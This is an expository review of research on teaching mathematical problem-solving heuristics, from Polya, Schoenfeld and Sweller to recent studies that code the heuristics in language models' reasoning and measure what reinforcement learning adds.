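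Nine months later the task was about a trader who gives up a quarter of his buckets and one more at each of three customs posts, and has 23 left. The pair who had answered 255 recognised the similarity to the earlier problem and worked backwards again. This time they correctly added the one first, which gave them 24, but then added a quarter of 24 and got 30. Since 24 is three quarters of the number before the trader gave up a quarter, they needed to add a third, which gives 32 and, after two more steps, 60. They checked and saw that 30 did not work, but eventually carried on with the calculation anyway. None of the three pairs solved either problem correctly, although they used more heuristics at the end. Three pairs cannot show how common this is, but counting heuristics would show progress here even though the pairs solved no more problems than before.

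### Pooled results for general strategies

In an early American study, Lucas had two groups of university students, 30 in all, work on problems for between eight and thirteen weeks (accounts differ). He gave one group additional guidance on heuristics and on writing up solutions carefully. This group did significantly better in the final interviews, but the advantage was modest. In a 1992 review of the research, quoted by Brockmann-Behnsen and Rott, Schoenfeld also found that students who used more heuristics did better on tests of ability and problem solving, but that "the effects were relatively small".

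A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, usually expressed in standard deviations. Hembree's 1992 meta-analysis covered both experiments and correlational studies of mathematical problem solving. Brockmann-Behnsen and Rott cite it, along with Schoenfeld's review, as an overview of the evidence that heuristic use goes with better performance. That correlation doesn't show that teaching heuristics improves performance, for the same reason that Kantowski's comparison doesn't.

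*The Influence of the Use of Polya's Heuristic Strategies* (Wahab, Dasari and colleagues, 2024) gives a much more favourable figure. It pooled 15 Indonesian experiments comparing lessons built on Polya's four phases with conventional lessons, and found an average effect of 1.13 standard deviations. If that were right, the average pupil in a Polya class would do better than 87% of pupils in conventional classes. All 15 effects were positive, but the published figures show much larger effects in the smaller studies.

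| Pupils per group | Number of studies | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 26 | 6 | 1.64 |
| 30 to 32 | 4 | 1.07 |
| 36 to 50 | 5 | 0.73 |

This is the pattern we would expect if journals mostly publish positive results. Results from small groups vary more by chance, so a small study needs a large effect to reach significance, and small studies that find little may never be published. Small classes might also benefit more, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference this large. Wahab and colleagues found no sign of publication bias. They relied partly on a test that estimates how many unpublished studies with no effect would cancel the result, and they miscalculated its threshold as 750 instead of 85. Their figure of 1,170 exceeds both thresholds, but the test cannot show whether the published effects are too large.

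Even 0.73 probably overstates the effect of the heuristics themselves. The comparison classes had conventional lessons, so the figure also includes any benefit from spending more time on problems and from a teacher trying something new.

The evidence for teaching control is better. Hitt (2023), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of interventions based on metacognition and self-regulation*, screened 1,761 records and found 60 suitable studies of pupils aged 3 to 18, with an average effect on mathematics achievement of 0.46. Programmes that had pupils solve problems in a fixed sequence and question themselves at each step did better than the others. Hitt's tests found no publication bias, but dissertations reported smaller effects than journal articles. Since dissertations usually become available regardless of their results, the true average may be somewhat below 0.46. The studies measured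 general mathematics achievement, which makes the result more useful to schools but provides little evidence about unfamiliar problems.

### Teaching types of word problem

Suppose Maya has 12 stickers, which is 5 more than Leo has. How many does Leo have? A pupil who sees "more" and adds will answer 17. In schema-based instruction, pupils learn that this is a comparison problem, with a larger amount, a smaller amount and a difference. They draw or fill in a diagram for that type, see that 12 is the larger amount, and subtract to get 7. Schema-based transfer instruction also teaches pupils to recognise a familiar problem type when the wording or layout changes.

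Lein, Jitendra and Harwell (2020), in *Effectiveness of Mathematical Word Problem Solving Interventions for Students With Learning Disabilities*, pooled 31 experiments with pupils who had learning disabilities or difficulties in mathematics. The average effect was 0.56 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.72), which would put the average taught pupil ahead of about 71% of the comparison pupils. Schema-based transfer instruction had larger effects than ordinary schema-based instruction and than strategy instruction, the category closest to Polya's advice. These comparisons are between studies that also differed in their pupils and tests, so they do not prove that schemas are better than general strategies. The 0.56 average combines these kinds of instruction, so it is not an estimate of the effect of teaching heuristics alone.

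The average effect is higher in primary schools. *The effectiveness of mathematical word problem-solving interventions among elementary schoolers* (Vessonen, Hellstrand and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 reports on 20,456 pupils in grades 1 to 6 and found an average effect of 0.95. *A Meta-Analysis of Mathematics Word-Problem Solving Interventions for Elementary Students* (Myers, Witzel and colleagues) also found a large average effect in 52 studies of pupils with difficulties. *Exploring the effectiveness of word problem strategy* (2025) compared combinations of methods and found that the most effective ones for pupils with difficulties combined schemas with a progression from physical objects to pictures to symbols. Also teaching pupils to monitor their own work helped.

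The size of these effects depends heavily on how researchers measured them. Lein and colleagues found larger effects when researchers wrote the test than when they used a standardised one, and when researchers rather than teachers taught the lessons. A test written for the study contains the types of problem that the taught pupils have practised and the comparison pupils may hardly have seen. Vessonen and colleagues also found that the effect varied with the type of test and the quality of the study. The University of Helsinki's summary of their work, *Mathematical word problem-solving interventions' effectiveness*, advises readers to check whether the test or poor study design produced a large effect. Unlike Lein and colleagues, it reports similar effects whoever taught the lessons.

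Instruction by problem type probably helps pupils, and by more than most changes a teacher could make. Schoenfeld's calculus students succeeded in a similar way, by learning to choose among a short list of integration techniques. Once a pupil can recognise a comparison problem and knows the diagram for it, the problem is routine in Polya's sense. That is a good reason to teach this way, but it leaves open how the same pupil would do on a problem that fits none of the types.

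### Random assignment and official reviews

Schumacker and Beasley's *The Use of Problem Solving Strategies in Teaching Mathematics* reports two studies that randomly assigned students to learn problem-solving strategies or to a control condition, which removes the worry that the taught students were different from the start. In both studies, the students who learned strategies scored significantly higher on mathematics tests. In schools, though, randomising students is not enough if each condition has only one or two teachers. A fair trial would have to randomly assign many teachers or whole schools and use a test written by someone outside the project.

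In the United States, official reviewers rate studies partly on such grounds. In 2012, the What Works Clearinghouse gave the middle of its three ratings to *The Effects of Cognitive and Metacognitive Strategy Instruction*, a 1992 experiment in which Marjorie Montague taught problem-solving strategies to middle school students with learning disabilities. Marzano Research's *Improving Mathematical Problem-Solving* (2025), which explains the official guide for grades 4 to 8 to teachers, advises choosing nonroutine problems when they want students to think strategically. It rates the evidence for the recommendation containing this advice as "minimal".

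A broader review from England, *Evidence for Review of Mathematics Teaching* (Hodgen et al., 2018), drew on 66 meta-analyses of more than 3,000 studies for the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research on teaching. It still found significant gaps in the evidence, especially on how to teach particular topics, and any bias in the original studies would carry over into its findings. Boylan argues that Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, misused studies of problem solving in its own review of mathematics teaching and made recommendations that conflict with the national curriculum.

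## Why do students who know a heuristic often fail to use it?

One student in Schoenfeld's 1979 experiment had the list of strategies on her desk and still began by multiplying out an inequality. Schoenfeld argues that a name such as "examine special cases" describes what experts do without telling a beginner what to do. Teachers therefore have to teach the many techniques that each name covers, and students also need suitable beliefs about mathematics and control over how they use what they know. The psychologist John Sweller and several colleagues instead argue that skilled solvers draw on a large store of knowledge about particular kinds of problem, and that general strategies are either unteachable or already known to everyone.

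### One name, many techniques

Someone who already uses a strategy will recognise it in Polya's description. Schoenfeld (1992) argues in *Learning to think mathematically* that a beginner needs more detail, and he shows why with three problems that can all be solved by looking at special cases.

The first problem is to find a formula for 1/2! + 2/3! + ... + n/(n + 1)!, where n! means 1 × 2 × ... × n. As in the 1979 experiment, the whole number n is the cue to try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first three totals, 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24, fall short of 1 by 1/2, 1/6 and 1/24, which suggests the formula 1 − 1/(n + 1)!.

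In the second problem, P(x) and Q(x) are polynomials with the same coefficients in opposite orders, and the solver has to find how their roots are related. Trying degrees n = 1, 2, 3 can waste a lot of time. The case n = 1 hints at the answer, but n = 2 involves the quadratic formula and n = 3 a much messier one. A polynomial that is already factored works better, such as P(x) = (2x + 1)(x + 4)(3x − 2). Reversing its coefficients gives Q(x) = (x + 2)(4x + 1)(3 − 2x). The roots of P are −1/2, −4 and 2/3, and those of Q are −2, −1/4 and 3/2, so each root of Q is the reciprocal of a root of P. This holds in general because if r is a nonzero root of P, then Q(1/r) = P(r)/rⁿ = 0.

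The third problem starts with any two numbers and makes each later term the average of the two before it. The task is to find whether the sequence converges and, if so, to what limit. Starting with 0 and 1 gives 0, 1, 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 11/16, ... Each step is half as long as the last and in the opposite direction, so the terms converge to 2/3. Any other starting pair gives the same sequence, shifted and stretched, so the limit is always two thirds of the way from the first number to the second. The cue is that the sequence is built from its own earlier terms, and the useful special cases are the starting values 0 and 1.

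Students who had learned only to try n = 1, 2, 3 would probably go wrong on the polynomials, even though "examine special cases" is correct advice there. Some cues are also hard to see. A question about the sum of the first 97 odd numbers contains no n, but 97 plays the same role, and the running totals 1, 4, 9 and 16 suggest the answer 97², or 9,409. Schoenfeld thinks one could find a dozen more techniques under "special cases" alone, and that almost all of Polya's strategies divide in the same way. Mathematicians probably learned most of these techniques, and the cues for them, by encountering them repeatedly without a name for them.

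This would explain why early experiments were disappointing. Wilson in 1967 and Smith in 1973 compared general heuristics with specific ones, and both found that the strategies they taught did not transfer to new topics. Edward Begle reviewed the research in 1979 and concluded that problem-solving strategies are often "both problem- and student-specific", so the hope of finding one or a few to teach everybody was too simple. His conclusion fits Schoenfeld's view that the usual names are too broad and Sweller's view equally well.

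Schoenfeld's course taught the narrower techniques. He gave students several problems that one technique could solve and pointed out the features that suggested it. Over the following weeks he assigned such problems less often, so students had to notice those features without prompting. He reports that they improved on problems like those they had practised, on problems that needed the same methods but looked different, and on problems from collections that he had not matched to any strategy. The last result is his best evidence, because it comes close to far transfer. But Schoenfeld designed and taught the course himself, and it also covered control, so we cannot tell from this result how much the heuristics contributed.

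### Resources, control and beliefs

The theory in Schoenfeld's 1985 book *Mathematical Problem Solving* has four parts: heuristics, resources, control and beliefs. In 1992 he added a fifth, the practices of a mathematical community, such as defending a conjecture to classmates.

Resources are the facts and procedures a solver can call on, including false ones. Suppose a student has to construct a circle that touches two crossing lines, one of them at a marked point. A sensible heuristic is to recall the related problem of drawing a circle that touches all three sides of a triangle. The centre of that circle lies where the lines that halve the triangle's angles meet. A student who wrongly remembers that it lies where the medians meet (the lines from each corner to the middle of the opposite side) may choose the right heuristic and still draw the wrong line.

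To study control, Schoenfeld used more than a hundred videotapes of high school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. In about 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and never reconsidered it. One pair worked this way for the full 20 minutes and then could not explain how their approach would have helped. Schoenfeld also recorded a mathematician who began a difficult problem with fewer of the relevant facts at hand than most of the students. He spent more than half his time making sense of the problem, commented repeatedly on his progress, dropped several unpromising ideas and solved it.

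Schoenfeld spent about a third of class time walking among small groups and asking three questions: what exactly are you doing, why are you doing it, and how does it help you? At first the students had no answers. By the end of the term they were discussing the questions before he arrived. After the course, fewer than 20% of attempts followed the pattern of choosing an approach quickly and never reconsidering it, and the students solved more problems. One pair gave up a mistaken first idea after a few minutes, spent eight and a half minutes on complicated calculations, stopped again, started over and soon found the solution.

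This is a large change, and it explains how students can know a useful heuristic but never get to it, since a wrong first choice can use up all their time. But Schoenfeld gives no comparable figures for students who did not take the course, and his students had also spent a semester learning heuristics and solving problems. He describes a study by Lester, Garofalo and Kroll that suggests control depends partly on resources. The researchers taught two seventh-grade classes to monitor their own work, for 16 hours over 12 weeks, and concluded that such teaching works best within a specific topic. The teacher also found it hard to keep acting as a monitor when pupils were struggling with basic mathematics.

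Students' beliefs about how long problems should take affect whether they look for a second approach. Schoenfeld observed a dozen high school geometry classes for a year and found that the students worked only on short exercises. One test gave them 54 minutes for 25 questions, and the teacher advised them to know their constructions "cold" so that they would not have to think for long. Students in grades 9 to 12 estimated that a typical homework problem should take 2.2 minutes if they understood the material, and that 11.7 minutes was long enough to decide that a problem was impossible. A student who believes this will give up before most heuristics can help.

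Other beliefs make checking seem pointless. In an American national assessment published in 1983, students had to work out how many buses a group of people needed. Among those who did the division correctly, the most common answer was "31 remainder 12". These students thought mathematics only required them to perform the calculation and write down the result.

### The case for stored knowledge

Sweller, Clark and Kirschner (2010) argue in *Teaching general problem solving does not lead to mathematical skills or knowledge* that chess masters win because they have stored tens of thousands of positions along with the best move for each. They cite an experiment in which Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters placed about 70% of the pieces correctly and weekend players about 30%. When Chase and Simon later repeated the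 test with pieces placed at random, the masters did no better than the others.

One explanation is that students can know a heuristic by name but have no schema that connects it with the problem in front of them. A schema is a stored pattern that links a type of problem to the steps that solve it, and experienced solvers have many. In one experiment that Schoenfeld cites, a listener heard only the words "a river steamer" and predicted a problem about travelling upstream and downstream.

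People without a schema usually compare their current position with the goal and look for a step that reduces the difference, a method called means-ends analysis. Someone solving 3x + 5 = 20 might subtract 5 from both sides because the goal is to get x alone. *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), which introduced Sweller's theory, argues that this search takes up much of a person's limited mental capacity and leaves little for learning the schema. If so, a student can solve a page of practice problems and still not recognise the next one as the same type.

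Worked examples reduce this load because the student reads a solution instead of searching for one. In algebra experiments published in 1985, students who studied worked examples spent less time than students who solved the same problems, and later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (2023) combined 55 studies and found an average effect of 0.48 standard deviations. This is good evidence that beginners learn more from examples than from unaided practice.

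Research on worked examples provides only limited evidence against teaching heuristics. In Sweller and Cooper's 1985 experiments, studying examples helped only on problems with the same structure as the examples. Later experiments found some benefit on new problems too, but students who already know the material well can learn more by solving problems themselves. Most of these experiments compare examples with practice, so they do not test whether naming a strategy adds anything. Schoenfeld's small 1979 experiment did test this, and only the group that was told the strategies' names improved. Sweller could reply that the names helped students form schemas for those types of problem, which is a reasonable interpretation because the experiment tested transfer to similar problems.

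### Can anyone teach a general strategy?

Tricot and Sweller (2013), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Why Teaching Generic Skills Does Not Work*, make the stronger claim that general strategies, such as working backwards, don't need to be taught. They borrow the psychologist David Geary's distinction between knowledge that humans evolved to pick up without lessons, such as how to speak or recognise faces, and knowledge that schools have to teach, such as how to read. They place general strategies in the first group because they consider them too useful for people to depend on schools to learn them.

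Tricot and Sweller's evidence is mainly that they could not find a randomised experiment that taught a general strategy, changed one factor at a time and then tested far transfer. The Centre for Independent Studies (2022), an Australian think tank, adds that people who favour teaching critical and creative thinking almost never name a general strategy they learned to use themselves. That is a fair challenge, but people often can't say where they learned a skill, and Schoenfeld's mathematicians could not have listed their own techniques either.

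In 1989 Owen and Sweller argued in a mathematics education journal that students fail to transfer what they learn because they lack schemas or have not practised the rules until they are automatic. They called the evidence for teaching general strategies "very sparse" and wanted schools to spend the time on worked examples, knowledge of particular topics and problems with modified goals. To modify a goal, a teacher might ask students to find every angle they can in a figure instead of one named angle, which removes the goal that drives means-ends analysis. *The Case for Instruction in the Use of General Problem-Solving Strategies*, a 1990 reply in the same journal, disputed their view of the evidence and pointed out that several countries were already writing such strategies into their curricula.

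On far transfer, Owen and Sweller had the stronger case, and later studies have not changed this much. Schoenfeld's course is the most promising counterexample, but it changed several factors at once. The German studies that isolated the effect of naming strategies tested students on problems similar to those they had practised. The lack of good experiments is a reason to doubt far transfer, but Sweller and colleagues go further, writing that "there are no separate, general problem-solving strategies that can be learned".

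The chess evidence doesn't establish this either. It shows that masters remember more positions, and de Groot found no sign that they search further ahead than weaker players. Schoenfeld accepts that much apparent strategy use is really recognition, and he repeats an estimate that expertise takes about 50,000 stored patterns. But he adds that chess players also think strategically a lot at the limits of their ability, as mathematicians do on non-routine problems, which are the ones they care about. He also warns that a student who learns only which procedure goes with which feature will make mistakes and forget easily.

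The two sides partly agree. Tricot and Sweller accept that students can learn where a general strategy they already have is useful, and they count this as knowledge of a particular topic. Schoenfeld's advice to look at easily factored polynomials when a problem concerns roots is an example. The main remaining disagreement is about control. Schoenfeld thinks students can learn to stop, review and change course on many kinds of problems, while Tricot and Sweller hold that everything teachable belongs to a particular domain.

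### Breadth against guidance

Both accounts face the same trade-off. A strategy narrow enough to act on applies to few problems, and a broad one gives little guidance. *Problem solving in the mathematics curriculum* (Foster, 2023) gives the example of "draw a diagram". A student with a problem about cars may draw a car. In probability the advice can be more specific, because only a few kinds of diagram are common. To find the chance that two dice total 10, the student can draw a six-by-six table and count the 3 cells out of 36 that give this total. With three dice, the student would need six such tables or a tree diagram with 216 branches, so using the table well includes knowing when it stops being convenient.

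Foster proposes teaching "tactics" of about this size, such as drawing an auxiliary line in a geometry problem. A puzzle that Edward Langley published in 1922 shows why Foster thinks facts alone are not enough. A triangle has angles of 80, 80 and 20 degrees, and a line runs from each base corner to the opposite side, one at 60 degrees to the base and the other at 50. The solver has to prove that the line joining the points where they meet those sides makes an angle of 30 degrees with the line drawn at 60 degrees. The proof needs only school geometry, but many people who know all the facts can't find it. People have published more than 40 solutions, and all of them seem to depend on adding a line. Someone who knows this must still decide where to put the line, so the tactic does not make the puzzle routine.

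Foster proposes letting students struggle with a problem, showing them the tactic that solves it, and then mixing in similar-looking problems where the tactic fails. The mixing matters because, as Schoenfeld observed, many textbooks demonstrate, drill and test a strategy on the same kind of problem, which turns a heuristic into an algorithm. Foster's proposal is plausible, but he gives only examples and no experimental test.

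*Problem-Solving Instruction and Problem-Solving Transfer* tests the trade-off more directly by comparing four kinds of instruction that differed in how specific they were. Students who received general instruction learned significantly less during the lessons but did as well as the others on a later transfer task. Specific teaching therefore made learning more efficient without improving transfer, which suggests that performance at the end of a lesson can be a poor measure of how well students will transfer what they learned.

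Teaching narrow techniques also takes time. If Polya's list contained 20 strategies and each covered a dozen techniques, students would have 240 techniques to learn. At four practice problems each, the number Schoenfeld used per strategy in 1979, they would need 960 problems, and four were too few for the subgoals strategy. A school course can therefore teach only some of the techniques. Sweller's account has the same difficulty on a larger scale, since chess masters take at least ten years to build up their store of positions.

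### A learner that has read most of written mathematics

Most of these limits on time don't apply to a language model, since its training text probably includes Polya's advice and a huge number of worked solutions. Both accounts predict that such a model will do well on problems similar to those in its training text, so high scores on familiar kinds of problem don't show which account is right.

On Schoenfeld's account, a model should acquire resources and many of the narrow techniques from reading, because written solutions show small cases being tried where a whole number n appears. It should learn control much less well this way, because published solutions usually leave out the failed attempts. A model that imitates them should often stick with its first approach, as most of Schoenfeld's students did. It may also stop too early if most of the exercises it has read have short solutions.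 Reminding such a model to "examine special cases" should help little, while training it to review its progress and change course should help on many kinds of problem.

Sweller's account suggests that the model is more like a chess master. It should solve problems that match a stored pattern, including some the tester thinks are new, and its advantage should shrink when a change to a problem's structure means that no pattern fits. Training on more worked solutions should help with the types of problem they cover and few others. Naming a general strategy could still help by pointing out that a strategy the model already has applies to the problem, which is the limited kind of teaching that Tricot and Sweller allow.

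Parts of Sweller's argument do not apply to models. A model did not evolve to learn general strategies, so it must have learned any it has from text or later training. It can also refer back to thousands of words of its own working, so human memory limits are no reason to expect it to learn better from examples than from solving problems.

Schoenfeld's and Sweller's theories disagree most clearly about a model that is trained in control but taught no new mathematics. Schoenfeld's predicts that the model will solve more problems outside the areas it trained on, while Sweller's predicts little or no gain there. Researchers can test this more cleanly on models than on students, because they can train two copies of the same model on the same problems and vary only the training in control.

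## Which heuristics do language models use without being told?

Language models already use most of the strategies that mathematics teachers name. Reasoning models also explore, check their work and change direction far more than ordinary models do. Researchers learn this by labeling the steps in the models' written reasoning, much as education researchers do with recordings of students thinking aloud. The results give some support to Schoenfeld's view that control is a separate skill, although a model's text is not always a reliable record of how it reached its answer.

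### Coding a chain of thought

In *SHAPE of Thinking*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) adapted the method that Koichu, Berman and Moore used with eighth graders. They split a chain of thought into content units, each the longest unbroken stretch of text that fits one interpretation, and labeled each unit with the heuristics used in it. Their eleven families of heuristics come from Polya and later classifications.

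| Family | What the solver does |
|---|---|
| Change the representation | Turns words into an equation or a figure |
| Reinterpret an object | Treats something in the problem as a different kind of thing |
| Add notation or structure | Names an unknown, draws an auxiliary line |
| Rephrase the problem | Identifies its type, sets subgoals, picks out the key condition |
| Simplify for now | Solves an easier version first |
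| Divide into cases | Splits the problem into parts that together cover it |
| Argue by contradiction | Assumes the claim is false and derives something impossible |
| Use related knowledge | Recalls a similar problem or a theorem |
| Explore | Tries particular values, looks for patterns or symmetry |
| Work backwards | Starts from the goal |
| Verify and look back | Checks a result, reviews progress, abandons a failing approach |

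There is no separate family for looking for an invariant. The last family combines checking with control, so it is hard to tell from the totals whether a model has good strategies or manages them well. Units that contain no heuristic are labeled as routine calculation, repetition, irrelevant remarks or the final answer.

Suppose 120 chickens and rabbits have 328 legs in total, and a model has to find how many there are of each. In Song and colleagues' example, the model first writes c + r = 120 and 2c + 4r = 328 (notation). It then considers trying 0, 1, 2 rabbits and so on, but decides that this would take too long (exploring, and looking back). Next it eliminates c to get 2r = 88, so there are 44 rabbits and 76 chickens (related knowledge). Finally it states the answer, which gets no heuristic label. A family's share of the solution is

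number of units labelled with that family ÷ total number of heuristic labels.

The four labels here come from four families, so each family has a 25% share. If the model also checked that 76 × 2 + 44 × 4 = 328, verification would have two of the five labels, or 40%, and the other three families 20% each. The shares of all eleven families make up the solution's profile. A profile doesn't record the order of the steps or whether they helped, so the abandoned idea of trying values counts as much as the elimination that solved the problem.

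Four people, including a graduate researcher in mathematics education, labelled 48 chains of thought (1,598 units) and settled their disagreements by discussion. In one unit, a model tested its counting method on the numbers 3 to 9. Some coders labelled this exploration, others a check or a simplified problem, and they eventually kept all three labels. Song and colleagues then compared labels from six language models with the human ones, using F1, a score that falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. The best model reached 77%, and the one the researchers use by default reached 70%.

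Individual labels are therefore often wrong, but averages over many solutions are more dependable. When two of the models labelled the same 1,370 chains of thought, the resulting profiles had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical proportions. Both models could still be making the same mistakes.

### When a small change needs a new method

Sweller's account of expertise predicts that models will struggle when a problem looks familiar but needs a different method. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a widely used collection of American competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two versions of each problem, changing as little as possible. The original method solves the simple version but not the hard one.

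In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 consecutive groups, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second speaker can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can speak in either order, so 20 of the 720 ordered choices succeed and the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved the hard version in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12.

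All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard versions. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94% of the originals, 95% of the simple versions and 78% of the hard ones. But the hard versions also need more advanced mathematics, so lower scores alone don't show that models were reusing old methods. After reading 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimated that such reuse caused 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They also found that showing a model the original problem and its solution could mislead it on the hard version.

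Song and colleagues asked whether models' strategies change when the problem changes. They ran six models on the original and rewritten versions of the 115 problems from the MATH test set and compared the resulting profiles. The last two columns give the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two profiles are identical and 1 when they have no family in common.

| Model | Original solved | Simple solved | Hard solved | Shift on simple | Shift on hard |
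|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 94% | 84% | 0.043 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 90% | 76% | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 92% | 95% | 71% | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think-RLVR | 97% | 94% | 76% | 0.041 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 62% | 58% | 31% | 0.152 | 0.253 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 67% | 70% | 41% | 0.197 | 0.231 |

Every model solved fewer of the hard versions than of the simple ones, and its strategies shifted more on the hard versions. The extra shift is modest for the four strongest models. If a solution used only two families in equal shares, moving 24 percentage points from one to the other would give a divergence of about 0.04, and moving 29 points about 0.07. The difference appears in the first five units, so it does not come only from extra checking at the end of long solutions.

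This is evidence against the idea that models repeat the old method whenever a problem looks familiar, but it is weaker evidence that they choose the right one. A model that is stuck will also try more values and abandon more approaches, which changes its profile too. The average can also hide individual cases like the round table, where a model that ignores the new condition may use the same strategies as before. Song and colleagues accept that some of this reuse may still occur. The more direct evidence of good choices is that Qwen3-8B solved 84% of the hard versions without any hint about the method.

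### Exploring, monitoring and checking

Schoenfeld divided his recordings of problem solvers into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying, and later added monitoring. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds an episode for stating the answer and applies the scheme to 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while solving 100 olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 labelled the sentences, and its labels matched those of human coders on 86% of a 7,067-sentence test set.

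Qwen3-32B is useful for comparison because the same model can answer directly or write a long chain of thought first. The table shows how it divided its tokens (words or pieces of words) among the episodes.

| Episode | With long reasoning | Answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| Analysing | 25.6% | 13.0% |
| Planning | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| Implementing | 36.9% | 65.8% |
| Exploring | 11.6% | 1.0% |
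| Verifying | 10.5% | 3.4% |
| Monitoring | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Answering | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Average length in tokens | 12,931 | 2,649 |

When it answers directly, the model behaves rather like the students in Schoenfeld's videotapes who chose an approach quickly and never reconsidered it. It uses about 26 tokens per problem for exploring, compared with about 1,500 when it reasons at length. Other ordinary models also mostly move from analysis to implementation, while reasoning models often alternate between exploring and monitoring. This is consistent with Schoenfeld's account, which predicts that imitating published solutions teaches little control.

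A model that checks its work more does not always control its effort better. On 50 grade-school word problems, Qwen3-32B with long reasoning used 56% of its tokens to verify its work, while DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, used 8%. A good problem solver would not spend more than half their effort checking easy arithmetic.

Li, Fan and colleagues also looked for patterns associated with correct answers in 500 solutions from five reasoning models. Solutions were more often right when exploring led to monitoring or a fresh analysis, and more often wrong when exploring took up a large share of the text or led straight to a check or a final answer. Schoenfeld would have expected this, but the cause is uncertain because harder problems produce both more exploring and more mistakes, and the statistical model controlled for a solution's length but not the problem's difficulty.

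### Models and people on the same problems

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) looked for 28 elements of reasoning, such as working backwards, dividing a problem into parts, verification and self-awareness, in 192,212 traces of model reasoning. They compared models with people on only 30 problems, using 450 model traces and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. Ten of these are story problems. The rest ask for a diagnosis or an analysis of a case, such as why a close friend takes two days to answer texts, so most of the comparison is not about mathematics.

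The models used every element that the people used. Adjusted for length, 25 of the 28 elements appeared more often in the models' reasoning than in the people's. Working backwards was fairly uncommon in both groups, averaging 0.35 for people and 0.46 for models on a scale from 0 to 2. People referred more often than models to their own abilities and to the situation they were in.

The two groups differed more in how they monitored themselves, especially when they went wrong. People's incorrect attempts were much less coherent than their correct ones and spent a larger share of the reasoning on control (25% against 17%), partly because people remarked that they weren't good at this type of problem. Models' incorrect attempts were almost as coherent as their correct ones but contained far less verification. Models also verified and evaluated their reasoning much less on open-ended problems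 than on story problems, while people did so about equally on both. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learned to check themselves by training on problems with checkable answers, and so do it less when there is no such answer.

The higher counts for models may mean little, because people thinking aloud leave out steps they find automatic, while a reasoning model writes almost everything down. The two elements that were more common in people are therefore more interesting. GPT-4.1 coded both groups' reasoning, and it may have coded polished writing more generously than transcribed speech. This could explain part of the difference in coherence, but it would not explain why models check less on open-ended problems.

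### What reinforcement learning adds

If base models already contain most heuristics, reinforcement learning might teach new ones or teach models to choose better among those they have. Song and colleagues compared successful solutions from four base models with those from versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For each base-model solution, they found the third most similar solution by the same model, based on the solutions' profiles. They then counted how often the trained version had produced at least one solution that was as similar or more so.

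If training had left the mix of strategies unchanged, about 88% of neighbourhoods should contain a solution from the trained version. With two similar sets of equal size, the chance that the three nearest solutions all come from the base model is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 8. The measured shares were 87%, 89% and 95% for three of the pairs, and 71% for Olmo-3-7B. Two comparisons of unrelated base models gave 35% and 44%.

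By this measure, training seems to have hardly changed the range of strategies in three of the pairs. Olmo's range narrowed after training, which fits the hypothesis that reinforcement learning concentrates on some of the strategies a base model already has. But the profiles are too coarse to rule out new techniques within a family. They also don't record order, so training could have changed when models use each strategy without changing how much they use it.

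Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this possibility by changing a base model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They first used a reasoning model's activations to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of move, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the base model towards that move when added to its activations. The base model then wrote the solutions while the reasoning model processed the same text. Whenever the two would have chosen a different next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

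| Qwen2.5-32B and its RL-trained version | Base model alone | Base model with steering | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| MATH competition problems | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |

Across four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the trained one while affecting only 5 to 12% of the tokens. Choosing the kind of move at random reduced this to 20 to 28% in the two models tested, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model worse, so both the moves and the choice of move mattered. In five models that had learned wholly or partly by imitating written reasoning, steering closed only about 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that imitation teaches new moves, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches models when to use moves they already have. They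 acknowledge that the low figure could also mean their vectors failed to capture what imitation taught.

This is close to Schoenfeld's distinction between heuristics and control. A base model that solves many more problems when something else chooses its moves appears to have the heuristics but lack the control. The experiment separates the two better than a classroom study can, because the base model's weights stay the same. Sweller could still reply that recognising which move a problem needs depends on a large store of mathematical patterns. The study can't settle this, since it tested the models only on familiar kinds of mathematics.

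The 76% average also overstates the result for harder problems. On competition mathematics, steering closed only 49 to 60% of the gap in the two larger models. Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors to predict the reasoning model's next token, so the vectors may carry some of what that model learned as well as what the base model knew.

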